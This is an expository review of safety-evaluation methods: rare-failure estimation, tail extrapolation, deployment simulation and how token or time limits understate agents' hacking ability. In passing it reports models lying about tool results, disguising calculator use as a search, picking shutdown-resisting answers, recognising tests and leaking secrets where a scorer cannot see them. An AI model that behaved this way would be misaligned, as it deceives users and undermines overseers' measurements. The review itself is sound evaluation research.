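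Suppose the mixture fails 10% of the time at α = 0.4, 3.2% at 0.5 and 1% at 0.6. The rate drops tenfold for every 0.2 increase in α, so extending the line to α = 1 gives a rate of one in 10,000. Extending the line also magnifies any error in it. If two of 100 runs at α = 0.6 fail instead of one, the estimate at α = 1 rises to about seven in 10,000.

Pernice and Aranguri tried this on Qwen 3 4B, using a variant of the model that no longer refuses. They took 200 requests from HarmBench, another benchmark of harmful requests, and kept those that the model refused in all of 100 runs. They divided these into requests that the model complied with at least once in 100,000 runs and requests that it never complied with. They scored each method on AUROC, the chance that it gives a higher estimate to a random request from the first group than to one from the second. Logit path extrapolation scored as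 well as plain sampling with up to 30 times fewer runs, and better than importance sampling.

This test scores a method on how well it orders the requests, so a method would get the same score if all its estimates were 100 times too low. The 30-fold saving therefore cannot be compared directly with the 10 to 20 times that Angell and colleagues report. The comparison also put importance sampling at somewhat of a disadvantage, because its runs were drawn from the fully unsafe variant instead of one chosen to keep the weights even.

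*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* tests the accuracy of two methods on Qwen3-8B. The failures were insecure pieces of code, such as a password check whose running time can leak information about the secret. A line through four points, with 1,024 graded runs in total, was typically off by a factor of 2.1. The paper's own method, ALE, uses all 1,024 runs at a single point and was typically off by a factor of 1.35 on the same rates.

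ALE can do this because the failing replies contain information about the slope. The failure rate at a given α is the sum of the probabilities of all failing replies. Differentiating the logarithm of that sum gives

**slope of log failure rate = average slope of log p_α(x) over failing replies**

where p_α(x) is the probability of reply x at that α, and the average is over failures as the model produces them. The two models' token probabilities, which the tester already has from generating the replies, are enough to calculate the slope for each one. Across 41 failure rates that direct counts could check, 37 of ALE's estimates were within a factor of three.

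### The origin in low-probability estimation

Work on this problem in language models dates to 2024, when the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released a paper by Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton. They used the term "low-probability estimation" for estimating how often a model's output has some property when random sampling would almost never produce an example. ARC was concerned about failures so serious that even one after release would be unacceptable, including failures by a model that behaves well only when its input looks like a test.

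In Wu and Hilton's experiments, only the input was random. The model always output its most likely next token, and the task was to estimate how often that would be a particular token. The models had one, two or four layers, and the true probabilities were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method had enough compute for about 65,000 model runs, so plain sampling would nearly always have given an estimate of zero.

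Importance sampling, applied here to the inputs, did best. Activation extrapolation, the alternative, fits a probability distribution to the model's internal values and calculates how often they would produce the token. It was less accurate, but it does not require finding any failures. ARC gives the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code computed from its input. It is infeasible to search for an input that produces a chosen hash, yet the probability of getting that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

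*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found that, in this same setting, importance sampling often gave estimates of zero for the rarest tokens. It also showed that the best method depends on which errors matter more. When underestimates were penalised heavily, an activation method that tends to overestimate could beat the paper's own less biased method. Safety testers will often want such a penalty, because an underestimate can let a dangerous model through, while an overestimate wastes some auditing effort.

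### When the variant fails in other ways

When the variant and the target fail differently, the estimate is usually too low. Suppose that in the earlier example, half of the target's failure probability comes from a kind of reply that makes up only one in 10,000 of the variant's failures. In 99 out of 100 batches of 500 runs, no such reply appears, and the estimate is about half the true rate. In the remaining batch, a single reply has a weight of 2.5 and pushes the estimate to about 50 times the true rate. The average over all batches is correct, as the proof requires, but hardly any single batch gives a correct estimate. The 99 low batches may also look reliable, because their weights can be quite even. Yang and colleagues warn that a tester cannot tell from the observed weights whether important failures are missing.

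The ALE experiments include real cases of this. They covered whole functions as well as short expressions, and a whole function can be insecure in several ways. For six of the 12 rates tested, the table gives the estimate as a multiple of the rate found by direct counting. The second column shows how many of the directly counted failures were programs that also appeared in the batch used for the estimates.

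| Rate by direct count | Failures also found in the batch | ALE's extrapolation | Importance sampling on the same batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.012% | 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| 0.010% | 0% | 0.86 | 11 |
| 0.008% | 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| 0.11% | 61% | 1.26 | 4.56 |
| 0.39% | 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| 0.72% | 100% | 1.21 | 0.94 |

Where the batch missed most of the target's failures, importance sampling was off by a factor of up to about 77. Extrapolation was usually more accurate in those cases, but it can also be based on the wrong failures, and one of its estimates was eight times too low. Where the batch contained nearly all of the target's failures, importance sampling was more accurate. A tester cannot know the values in the second column without the direct counts that these methods are meant to replace.

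As a partial check, ALE reports the importance-sampling estimate from the same batch alongside its own, and a large gap between the two is a warning. Another partial check is to use some of the budget for plain runs of the target. If none of these runs fails, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure probability that does not depend on the variant.

A false flag can distort the estimate as badly as a rare failure. Refusals are common in both models, so a typical refusal has a weight of about 1.25 when the variant refuses 80% of the time. If the grader wrongly flags one refusal in 500 runs, the estimate rises by 0.25 percentage points, which is 25 times the true rate in the example. A person can fix this with little effort by reading the few flagged replies with the largest weights.

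### When the trend bends

The straight line in logit path extrapolation is an empirical pattern, seen in the cases tested so far. Mixing logits changes the log-odds between any two next tokens linearly, but no theorem extends this to the failure rate of whole replies. The line also has to bend as the failure rate nears 100%, which it cannot exceed.

Measuring where failures are most common is therefore a mistake. In one ALE experiment on 35 failure rates, the tester moved the measuring point along a scale whose unit is the distance between the two original models. Only six estimates were within a factor of three when the point was moved one unit toward the variant's end, compared with 29 when it was two units in the other direction.

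ALE finds the straight part before using the grader. It makes a few runs at each of many points and measures how far the mixture's token probabilities have moved from the original model's. These ungraded runs made up over 70% of all runs for the short expressions. This approach is worthwhile when people do the grading, but it saves less when a cheap model does and the runs are the main expense.

### What access the methods need

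A developer usually has what these methods require, including earlier versions of the model with less safety training, but outside testers often do not. Angell and colleagues needed the model's weights to make their variant. Logit path extrapolation and ALE need the full list of next-token probabilities from both models at every step, so an interface that returns only text is not enough. Both models also have to divide text into the same tokens.

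*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that works without a variant. It starts many replies from the target model and pauses them at regular intervals to group the unfinished texts by how likely they seem to end in failure. Each text has a weight, and the weights sum to one. The method copies texts in sparse groups and drops some from crowded ones, then divides each group's total weight among the texts now in it. When the replies are complete, the total weight of those that fail is an unbiased estimate of the failure probability.

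Because all the text comes from the target, the tester can reuse it if the definition of failure changes. Liu and colleagues tested this on a very small story-writing model by lowering the score at which a story counted as toxic. With the broadest definition, estimates from the reused runs were mostly within about 2% of the reference rate. The estimate from Angell and colleagues' method, whose runs were drawn for the narrower definition, was 58% too low.

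But the saving in runs is modest. On a story prompt with a failure rate of about one in 80,000, the best version needed a little under half as many runs as plain sampling. Liu and colleagues also tested harmful requests on Llama-3.1-8B, with five batches of 1,024 runs each. Their average estimate was off by 14% for a request with a failure rate of 2.6%, and by 26% for one with a rate of 0.25%. Plain sampling with the same number of runs would typically have been off by about 9% and 28%, so there was no clear gain at these rates. Their implementation of Angell and colleagues' method did worse, with errors of 31% and 129%.

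The best version also reads the model's internal values. A simpler version needs only a score for each unfinished reply, but the tester must still be able to stop the model partway through a reply and have it continue from text the tester chooses. An outside tester who can't do this has to use plain sampling unless the developer agrees to run the estimate.

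## Predicting failures at deployment scale from a smaller test

A released model may answer billions of prompts a day, and its worst failures will probably come from prompts that no tester has seen. Estimating the failure probability of one known prompt doesn't help much in predicting these failures. Researchers have proposed two ways to predict them from a smaller test. Tail extrapolation measures how close each prompt in a small sample comes to causing a failure, and uses the riskiest ones to estimate how bad the worst prompt in a much larger sample would be. Deployment simulation uses the new model to replay real conversations and counts the failures.

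### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, introduced tail extrapolation for language models. The tester takes m prompts, estimates the per-item failure probability p of each, and converts it to a score:

**ψ = −log(−log p)**

The logarithms are natural. The score rises with p and spreads out the small probabilities. It is −2.6 for one in a million, −2.2 for one in 10,000, −1.5 for 1% and 0.4 for 50%.

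The next step uses the survival function S(ψ), the share of all prompts that score above ψ. In a sample of m prompts, the highest score has a survival of about 1/(m + 1), the second highest 2/(m + 1), and so on. Jones and colleagues assume that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the survival falls along a straight line:

**log S(ψ) = aψ + b**

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores by least squares. The worst of n prompts should have a survival of about 1/n, so the tester sets S to 1/n and solves for the score:

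**ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a**

Converting this score back into a probability gives the forecast for the worst prompt among n.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws tends towards one of three families of distributions. In one of them, the Gumbel family, the log survival is linear in the tail. A model's scores may not belong to this family, so the line is an assumption that has to be checked against data.

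Suppose a tester has 1,000 prompts. The riskiest fails once in 10,000 runs, the tenth riskiest fails once in a million, and the other eight lie on the line between them. Along this line, −log p shrinks by a factor of 1.5 each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, which gives these forecasts:

| Number of prompts | Failure probability of the worst prompt |
|---|---|
| 1,000 (the test) | 0.01% |
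| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1 million | 6.5% |

If the tester had run each of the 1,000 prompts once, they would almost certainly have seen no failures. But the forecast depends heavily on a few prompts. If the riskiest one had failed once in 1,000 runs instead of once in 10,000, and the other nine had stayed the same, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would have been about 14% instead of 1.7%.

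### Three kinds of risk

The same line gives three different forecasts. The table shows one of them, the worst-prompt risk, which is the highest failure probability among n prompts. This risk matters most when an attacker can reuse a prompt that works.

Behaviour frequency is the share of prompts whose failure probability exceeds a threshold. To forecast it, the tester finds the number of prompts, n, at which the worst prompt is expected to reach the threshold, then estimates the frequency as 1/n. In the example, about one prompt in 2.6 million would fail more than 10% of the time.

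Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of n prompts once:

**aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)**

In the example, the aggregate risk across 100,000 prompts is roughly 10%, about six times the worst-prompt risk, because many prompts each add a small probability of failure. Jones and colleagues also found that aggregate risk can be high when no single prompt is very likely to fail.

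### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a version of Claude trained to help with any request wrote 100,000 prompts. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to forecast results on sets of 10,000 to 90,000 others, with two Claude models and their base models. For comparison, they also fitted a log-normal distribution, which uses all the test scores instead of only the top ten.

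The forecast of worst-prompt risk was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit.

The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 for the log-normal fit. If 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, the rest must have been off by a factor of thousands on average. Many of those misses probably make no practical difference, because the probabilities spanned dozens of powers of ten and an error between two negligible values adds as much to the average as one between 0.01% and 10%. Forecasts from larger tests were more accurate. *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, Anthropic's summary of the work, reports that forecasts from 900 prompts for 90,000 were within a factor of ten 86% of the time.

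The gap was wider for behaviour frequency, where tail extrapolation was typically off by a factor of six or seven and the log-normal fit by a factor of 2,000 or more. In forecasts of aggregate risk from 1,000 prompts, tail extrapolation was typically off by a factor of about 20 and the log-normal fit by a factor of about 330.

In most of these tests, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability that the model would write one particular sentence containing the dangerous information, instead of running each prompt thousands of times. This calculation takes a single pass through the model, but it leaves out every other way of giving the same answer.

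In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues ran each of 10,000 prompts 100 to 500 times and looked for a telltale keyword anywhere in the reply. The forecasts were typically within a factor of 1.5. When no prompt in the test failed more than half the time but one in the larger set did, the forecast was above 50% in 75% of cases. This is closer to what a safety tester needs, but it covers only prompts that fail fairly often. With 100 runs per prompt, a tester can hardly measure a failure probability below 1%, and running 1,000 prompts that many times costs $4,900 at 4.9 cents a run. Jones and colleagues suggest saving money by dropping prompts unlikely to reach the top ten and using importance sampling to measure the rest.

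The method also worked for multiple-choice questions about misaligned actions, such as resisting a shutdown. The 100,000 varying inputs were system prompts for ordinary jobs in fields such as sales or medicine. The forecast of the highest probability of a misaligned answer was off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the log-normal fit. Jones and colleagues also used their forecasts to choose between two models for automated red-teaming.

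### Why the forecast can be too low

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, worked out where the errors come from. One source is chance, which usually makes the forecast too high. The tester assumes that about one prompt in 1,000 exceeds the highest of 1,000 scores. The score's true rarity varies between samples but, averaged on a log scale, it is about 1.8 times rarer than assumed. The discrepancy is much smaller for lower-ranked scores, so the score seems to rise faster with rarity than it really does, and the line overshoots. This fits Jones and colleagues' finding that only about a third of their forecasts were too low.

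A straight-line forecast overestimates the worst score if scores in the tail rise more and more slowly as prompts get rarer, and underestimates it if they rise faster and faster.

The most serious error occurs when the larger set contains a rare kind of prompt that the test missed. Suppose that in the earlier example, one prompt in 5,000 uses a trick that works half the time. A test of 1,000 prompts has an 82% chance of containing none of these, in which case the forecast for 100,000 prompts would still be 1.7%, even though about 20 of them would use the trick. The ten highest scores in the test could lie perfectly on a line without revealing the problem.

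An earlier version of the paper, whose abstract appeared at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference as *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, describes over-prediction, the safer error, as typical. In the later version, however, Schwarzer and Niekum also tested forecasts on real prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. They forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven open models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one sample, chosen to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts for 2,050 others was about 60 times too low.

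The prompts may explain the difference from Jones and colleagues' results. For each substance, they had one model write all the prompts from the same instructions, so the prompts were probably much more alike than those of real users. A developer who cares about real use should therefore not count on the forecast being too high.

### Training a model to fail predictably

If a model's behaviour on common prompts is a poor guide to its behaviour on rare ones, no formula can extrapolate from one to the other. Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts at random into a small test set and a large deployment set, forecast the highest deployment scores from the test set, and train the model to reduce the squared error of the forecast.

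A model's failures could also become more predictable because it fails more often. In a trial without protection against this, the prediction error shrank, but the highest failure probability on new prompts rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main version of the method therefore blocks any part of an update that would raise a prompt's risk score.

In the main language-model experiment, a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, played a game in which it had to keep a password secret. An algorithm had optimised 0.32% of the prompts to extract the password, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of these, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. On new passwords, the training method reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold, compared with less than sixfold for ordinary safety training. It lowered the worst-case risk about as much as ordinary safety training did.

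In a second experiment, an agent had to cross a grid without stepping on traps. The new method reduced the squared error of the forecasts 14-fold, but simply training the agent to perform better reduced it 15-fold. When Schwarzer and Niekum also corrected each forecast for its average bias, the reduction was 52-fold with their method and 26-fold with the simpler training.

The gain on real prompts was much smaller. A version of the training designed to change the model as little as possible reduced the squared error on the toxic WildChat prompts by a factor of 3.2, or the error itself by a factor of 1.8. The forecast improved for 33 of 40 sets of new prompts.

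All the trained models had at most 8 billion parameters. The training needs scores for a deployment-sized set of prompts, so it saves money only if the developer will later make many forecasts from small tests. It also trains the model against the measure that the tester relies on. A model might, for example, learn to leak the password later in its reply, where the score does not register it. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this by sampling 8,064 longer replies from each of their 4-billion-parameter models. The original model leaked the password in 388 replies and the trained model in none.

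### Replaying real conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, published by OpenAI in June 2026 (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues), describes a five-step method that does not use extrapolation.

1. Draw a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, cut each one off after a user's message, and remove information that identifies the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
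3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix the instructions for a grader for each kind of misbehaviour, and use the share of replies it flags as the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare.

Because the conversations are real, the new model is also less likely to recognise that it is being tested.

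The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. It excluded conversations with attachments, conversations from business accounts, and API use. The graders tracked 20 categories, including hate, help with violent crime, and lying about tool results.

Williams and colleagues fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes, but after the model's release because of a late improvement to the simulation. The tests on GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

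### Predicting the direction of a change

The simplest use of a forecast is to predict whether a behaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models fail. In 13 cases across three releases, the rate of a kind of disallowed content changed at least 1.5-fold. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 cases (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in seven (54%).

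Three of the six wrong predictions from the difficult prompts were about extremism. No model failed on any of the extremism prompts, so the test predicted no change. Excluding extremism, the simulation was right in nine of ten cases and the difficult prompts in seven, but ten cases are too few to show how much better the simulation is. When small changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

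### Predicting the rate itself

The simulation also estimates a rate for each behaviour, which a set of deliberately difficult prompts cannot do directly. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. A simpler method, which requires no simulation, is to assume that the new model will fail as often as the last one. The table compares the two methods for six of the 20 categories, in failures per 100,000 replies.

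| Behaviour | GPT-5.2's actual rate | Simulation's forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Made-up facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation was closer than the previous rate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, so Williams and colleagues found no overall gain from using it. They point out that the simulation did better in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold. But a developer learns which categories those are only after release, and selecting categories because their rates changed guarantees that the previous rate predicts them poorly.

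Made-up facts hurt the simulation's average score most, followed by calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting the action as a search. Calculator hacking had the largest proportional error, with a forecast 21 times too low. To find out why the forecasts were wrong, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer its own users' conversations again inside the simulation, so any difference from the real rates had to come from the simulation and not from a change in what people asked. Differences between the simulated and real environments explained most of the largest errors. If the two had matched perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

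Engineering can therefore fix much of the problem, and OpenAI seems to have made progress. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report, gives a median difference of a factor of 1.2 between simulated and real rates for GPT-5.5. That figure measures how well the simulation reproduces the behavior of a model already in use, which is easier than forecasting a new model's behavior. OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation too much. To check its forecasts, a developer has to keep the old version of the simulation running until the real rates are known.

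There is less evidence that an automated search can find new kinds of misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues found that their search would have caught calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, before the model's release. But this was the only new kind of misalignment they knew of in the ChatGPT conversations they studied, and it was fairly common, so the result is weak evidence of how often the search would miss something subtler.

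### Simulating agents

Agents are harder to simulate because their behaviour depends on files, websites and other things that have changed since the original conversation. Letting an untested model act on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses, giving it the original record, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

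The test used about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. When a model was shown a real run and a simulated one and had to pick the real one, it chose the simulated run 49.5% of the time, almost the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulation lacked the extra information, the figure was 11.6%. Rates of misbehaviour were also close to the real ones when GPT-5.4 repeated its own tasks, which matters because runs that look real can still contain too many or too few failures.

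OpenAI has since used the approach before a major release. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, the new model received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

### What outside testers can do

Only the developer has recent private conversations. Williams and colleagues tested how well an outsider could predict failures by replaying 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 on three GPT-5 models. The average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent ChatGPT conversations. Using WildChat, they correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

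Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader increased the average error for misaligned behaviour from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance. An outside tester could therefore learn roughly which failures are common and which are rare, but could easily misjudge a change of less than a factor of two or three. At the earlier price of 4.9 cents for a short graded run, 100,000 replies would cost $4,900. The real cost would be higher, since conversations can be long and the study used a separate grader for each category.

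WildChat contains chats with older models and no modern agent tasks. It may also suit OpenAI's models better than others, because the conversations were with ChatGPT.

### Choosing between the two methods

With 100,000 runs, a tester could run 1,000 prompts 100 times each for tail extrapolation, or replay 100,000 conversations once each. The repeated runs would show whether any of the 1,000 prompts fails more than about 1% of the time, and the fitted line would give a rough forecast of how often the worst prompt in a much larger set would fail. The replayed conversations would measure average rates for many behaviours at once. For a behaviour that occurs in one in 10,000 replies, the replay would find about ten cases, so the standard error would be about a third of the rate.

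The same average failure rate can come from many prompts that rarely cause failures or from a few that always do. Ordinary users would see as many failures either way, but in the second case an attacker could find a prompt that works every time. Tail extrapolation can help distinguish the two cases if the test includes prompts of the kind that always cause failures, or milder versions of them.

A developer can also combine the methods by taking the prompts for tail extrapolation from recent conversations. Jones and colleagues recommend building the test from past use or a small trial release. This should make the sample more representative, but Schwarzer and Niekum's results suggest that the extrapolated line is most likely to be too low for real prompts.

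### New uses, adaptive users and very rare failures

Both methods assume that future prompts will resemble past ones. For GPT-5.4, changes in what people asked caused only modest errors, but that model replaced a similar one in the same product. A model with a new ability will get requests that appear in no earlier conversation. Williams and colleagues warn that their results do not show how well the simulation would work in that case.

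Tail extrapolation can be even more sensitive to a change in the prompts. In the password game, the squared error of the untrained model's forecast more than quadrupled when Schwarzer and Niekum took the test prompts only from the mildest group and the deployment prompts from the others. They also proved that, if the deployment is large enough, two sets of prompts that are almost identical by standard statistical measures can differ by any amount in their worst cases.

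Users who adapt to the model's replies cause a related problem. Jones and colleagues' simulated attackers wrote all their prompts before seeing any replies. Deployment simulation replays what people wrote to the previous model and stops after one new reply. If the new model gives an attacker a partial answer where the old one refused, the simulation does not show what the attacker would ask next. Williams and colleagues found no clear benefit from simulating more turns in early experiments, but these measured how well the method predicts rates in ordinary use, so they provide little evidence about a determined attacker.

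OpenAI says the simulation cannot be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. In the GPT-5.4 study, the threshold for new kinds of misbehaviour was higher, about one in 35,000, because OpenAI assumed that the automated search would reliably detect a new behaviour only after ten examples. A failure that occurs once in ten million messages has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million messages, but a service that handles a billion messages a day would produce about 100 such failures daily.

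Tail extrapolation can produce an estimate for failures this rare, but the evidence for it comes from much shorter extrapolations. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts of worst-prompt risk for sets up to 900 times as large as the test, whereas going from 1,000 prompts to a billion is a million-fold extrapolation. The forecast would also miss any failure that depends on something absent from the test, such as a particular phrase or a tool the model has not yet used. Testers have to search for those failures deliberately.

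## How token and time limits hide what a model can do

A test can include the right task and still miss a dangerous skill if the run stops before the model finishes. Agent tests limit each run by tokens, steps, time or money. If a model reaches the limit before solving the task, the tester records the same result as for a model that could never have solved it.

### A capped score is a lower bound

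Suppose a tester lets every run continue for up to 50 million tokens and notes the point at which it solves the task. The score at any smaller limit t is then

**S(t) = runs that solve the task within t tokens / all runs**

S(t) cannot fall as t rises, so the score at one limit is a lower bound on the score at every higher limit. If the curve is still rising where the test stops, the score at a higher limit may be much higher.

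One batch of long runs also gives a score for every smaller limit. But METR (2026), in a review of ways to measure ability, warns that these scores match those from separate short runs only if the agent works the same way whatever budget it expects. An agent that knows it has only one million tokens may explore less and finish sooner, so scores from the longer runs would understate what it can do within that limit.

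Time limits have a similar effect, and a model on a slow server can generate fewer tokens before time runs out. The command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench allows between 10 minutes and 3.3 hours per task, with a median of 15 minutes. Readers often cannot tell what limits a tester used. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) checked 61 published sources of benchmark results and found that 69% gave no token budget and 77% gave no time limit.

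A generous limit doesn't help if the agent stops before reaching it. PostTrainBench gives agents ten hours to improve a small language model. Several recent agents stopped after two to four hours on average, according to joelbkr's *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, a post by METR researchers. Longer runs on this benchmark tend to score higher, so the researchers think the agents could have done better.

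### What larger budgets revealed

In March 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular each reran part of their private hacking tests with much higher limits of 50 million tokens per run at AISI and 1,000 steps at Irregular. No model can hold 50 million tokens at once, so AISI used compaction, which replaces older parts of the agent's history with a summary, and Irregular did something similar. Older models gained somewhat from the larger budgets, but models released in November 2025 gained more and made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times the usual size. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

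In AISI's tests, success rates rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is 25 points over 4.6 doublings, or about 5.4 points per doubling. On the same trend, the next 5.4 points would require doubling the budget again, to 100 million tokens per run.

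The 8% figure is based on few tasks. AISI's full suite had 71 short hacking tasks at the time of McFadyen and colleagues' study, and 8% of 71 is about six. AISI says its samples were large enough to show the effect but too small to measure success rates precisely.

McFadyen and colleagues, most of them at AISI, then tested whether the pattern held outside hacking. They ran six models, from Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on five benchmarks with the same simple agent software. Each model made ten runs per task and could submit up to 999 answers per run. In half the runs, the model learned whether each answer was correct. The table shows, in percentage points, the average gain from raising the budget from its usual published level to the tested one, and the average gain from dividing the tested budget among ten runs instead of using it all in one.

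| Benchmark | Usual budget | Tested budget | Gain from the larger budget | Gain from dividing it among ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 18.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced maths) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 2.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 2.8 |
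| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 28.3 |

The gains on the two software benchmarks are small because they are measured from the most generous published tests, which already allow 7.3 million or 16 million tokens, and most of the improvement comes before that. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of the same research, starts from a lower budget and reports that raising it from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved software results by about 25%. A tester who caps software tasks at 1 million tokens to save money would miss this improvement.

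The study also reused AISI's results for ten models on the 71 hacking tasks. All ten were still improving at 50 million tokens. The study counted a model as still improving if, over the last doubling of tokens, it gained at a rate of at least one percentage point per tenfold increase. This is a low bar, because with five runs on each task, two runs that succeed in the last doubling are enough to clear it.

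Newer models did better mainly because they solved more tasks, and did so more consistently. They used fewer tokens per solution on four of the six benchmarks in this part of the analysis. But AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

### One long run or several short ones

A tester with a total of B tokens for a task can spend them on one run or divide them among k. If p(t) is the chance that a single run solves the task within t tokens, then

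**P(at least one of k runs succeeds) = 1 − (1 − p(B/k))ᵏ**

Suppose one run of 10 million tokens succeeds 40% of the time. Ten runs of 1 million tokens are better if each succeeds 8% of the time, because the chance of at least one success is then 57%. If each succeeds only 3% of the time, that chance falls to 26% and the long run is better.

In McFadyen and colleagues' results, ten short runs overtook one long run at a total of about 23,000 tokens on HealthBench and 219,000 on Humanity's Last Exam. On SWE-Bench Pro this happened only at 23 to 30 million tokens, because an agent has to read and change a lot of code before it can solve anything. Newer models generally gained less from splitting the tokens across ten runs. On FrontierMath, three of the six models did worse with ten short runs than with one long one, although that test had only 12 tasks.

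These figures count a task as solved if any of the ten runs solves it, so they apply to a user who can recognise the right answer. A hacker can do this by trying each exploit to see if it works. Someone with ten recipes for a toxin may have no safe or cheap way to find out which one is correct.

### Time horizons change with the budget

Testers often summarise an agent's ability as a time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that the agent completes with a given probability. METR estimates it by fitting a logistic curve to the agent's results. If t is the human time for a task, the curve can be written as

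**P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)**

where h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the value of t at which P is 0.8. If β is 1, it is a quarter of the 50% horizon, so the two are not interchangeable.

AISI uses the 80% horizon for hacking tasks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that experts were timed on over a third of the tasks and that the other times are estimates. With 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were well above that trend.

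AISI later recalculated the horizons with a budget of 50 million tokens. The horizon at the frontier rose from roughly 2 hours to 14, and the trend for models released over the past year became about 60% steeper. The Decoder reports a doubling time of 40 to 50 days, compared with 67 to 91 days at 2.5 million tokens. A government that tracked only the low-budget trend would expect a given level of hacking ability to arrive later than it will.

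The direction of this result is more reliable than the 14-hour figure. In May 2026, the longest task in AISI's suite took an expert 12 hours, and only six took eight hours or more. AISI wrote then that it could not calculate a horizon without the cap because success rates were too high. The 14-hour estimate therefore depends on the shape of the fitted curve beyond the longest task. METR has a similar problem with software tasks and considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. In January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of at least eight hours.

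*Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports a similar jump in a separate set of hacking tests. GPT-5.3 Codex's 50% horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when the testers reran its unsolved tasks with 10 million tokens. Some of that increase may have come from the second attempt rather than the extra tokens.

### Why a cap cuts off long tasks first

AISI compared human time with the fewest tokens any agent needed to solve each task, using 78 of its own hacking tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. The two are related by a power law:

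**tokens needed = c × (human time)ᵃ**

Here c is a constant and the exponent a is between about 0.7 and 1.0. A task that takes a person 60 times as long therefore needs about 18 to 60 times as many tokens, so a fixed token budget runs out on the longest tasks first. The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

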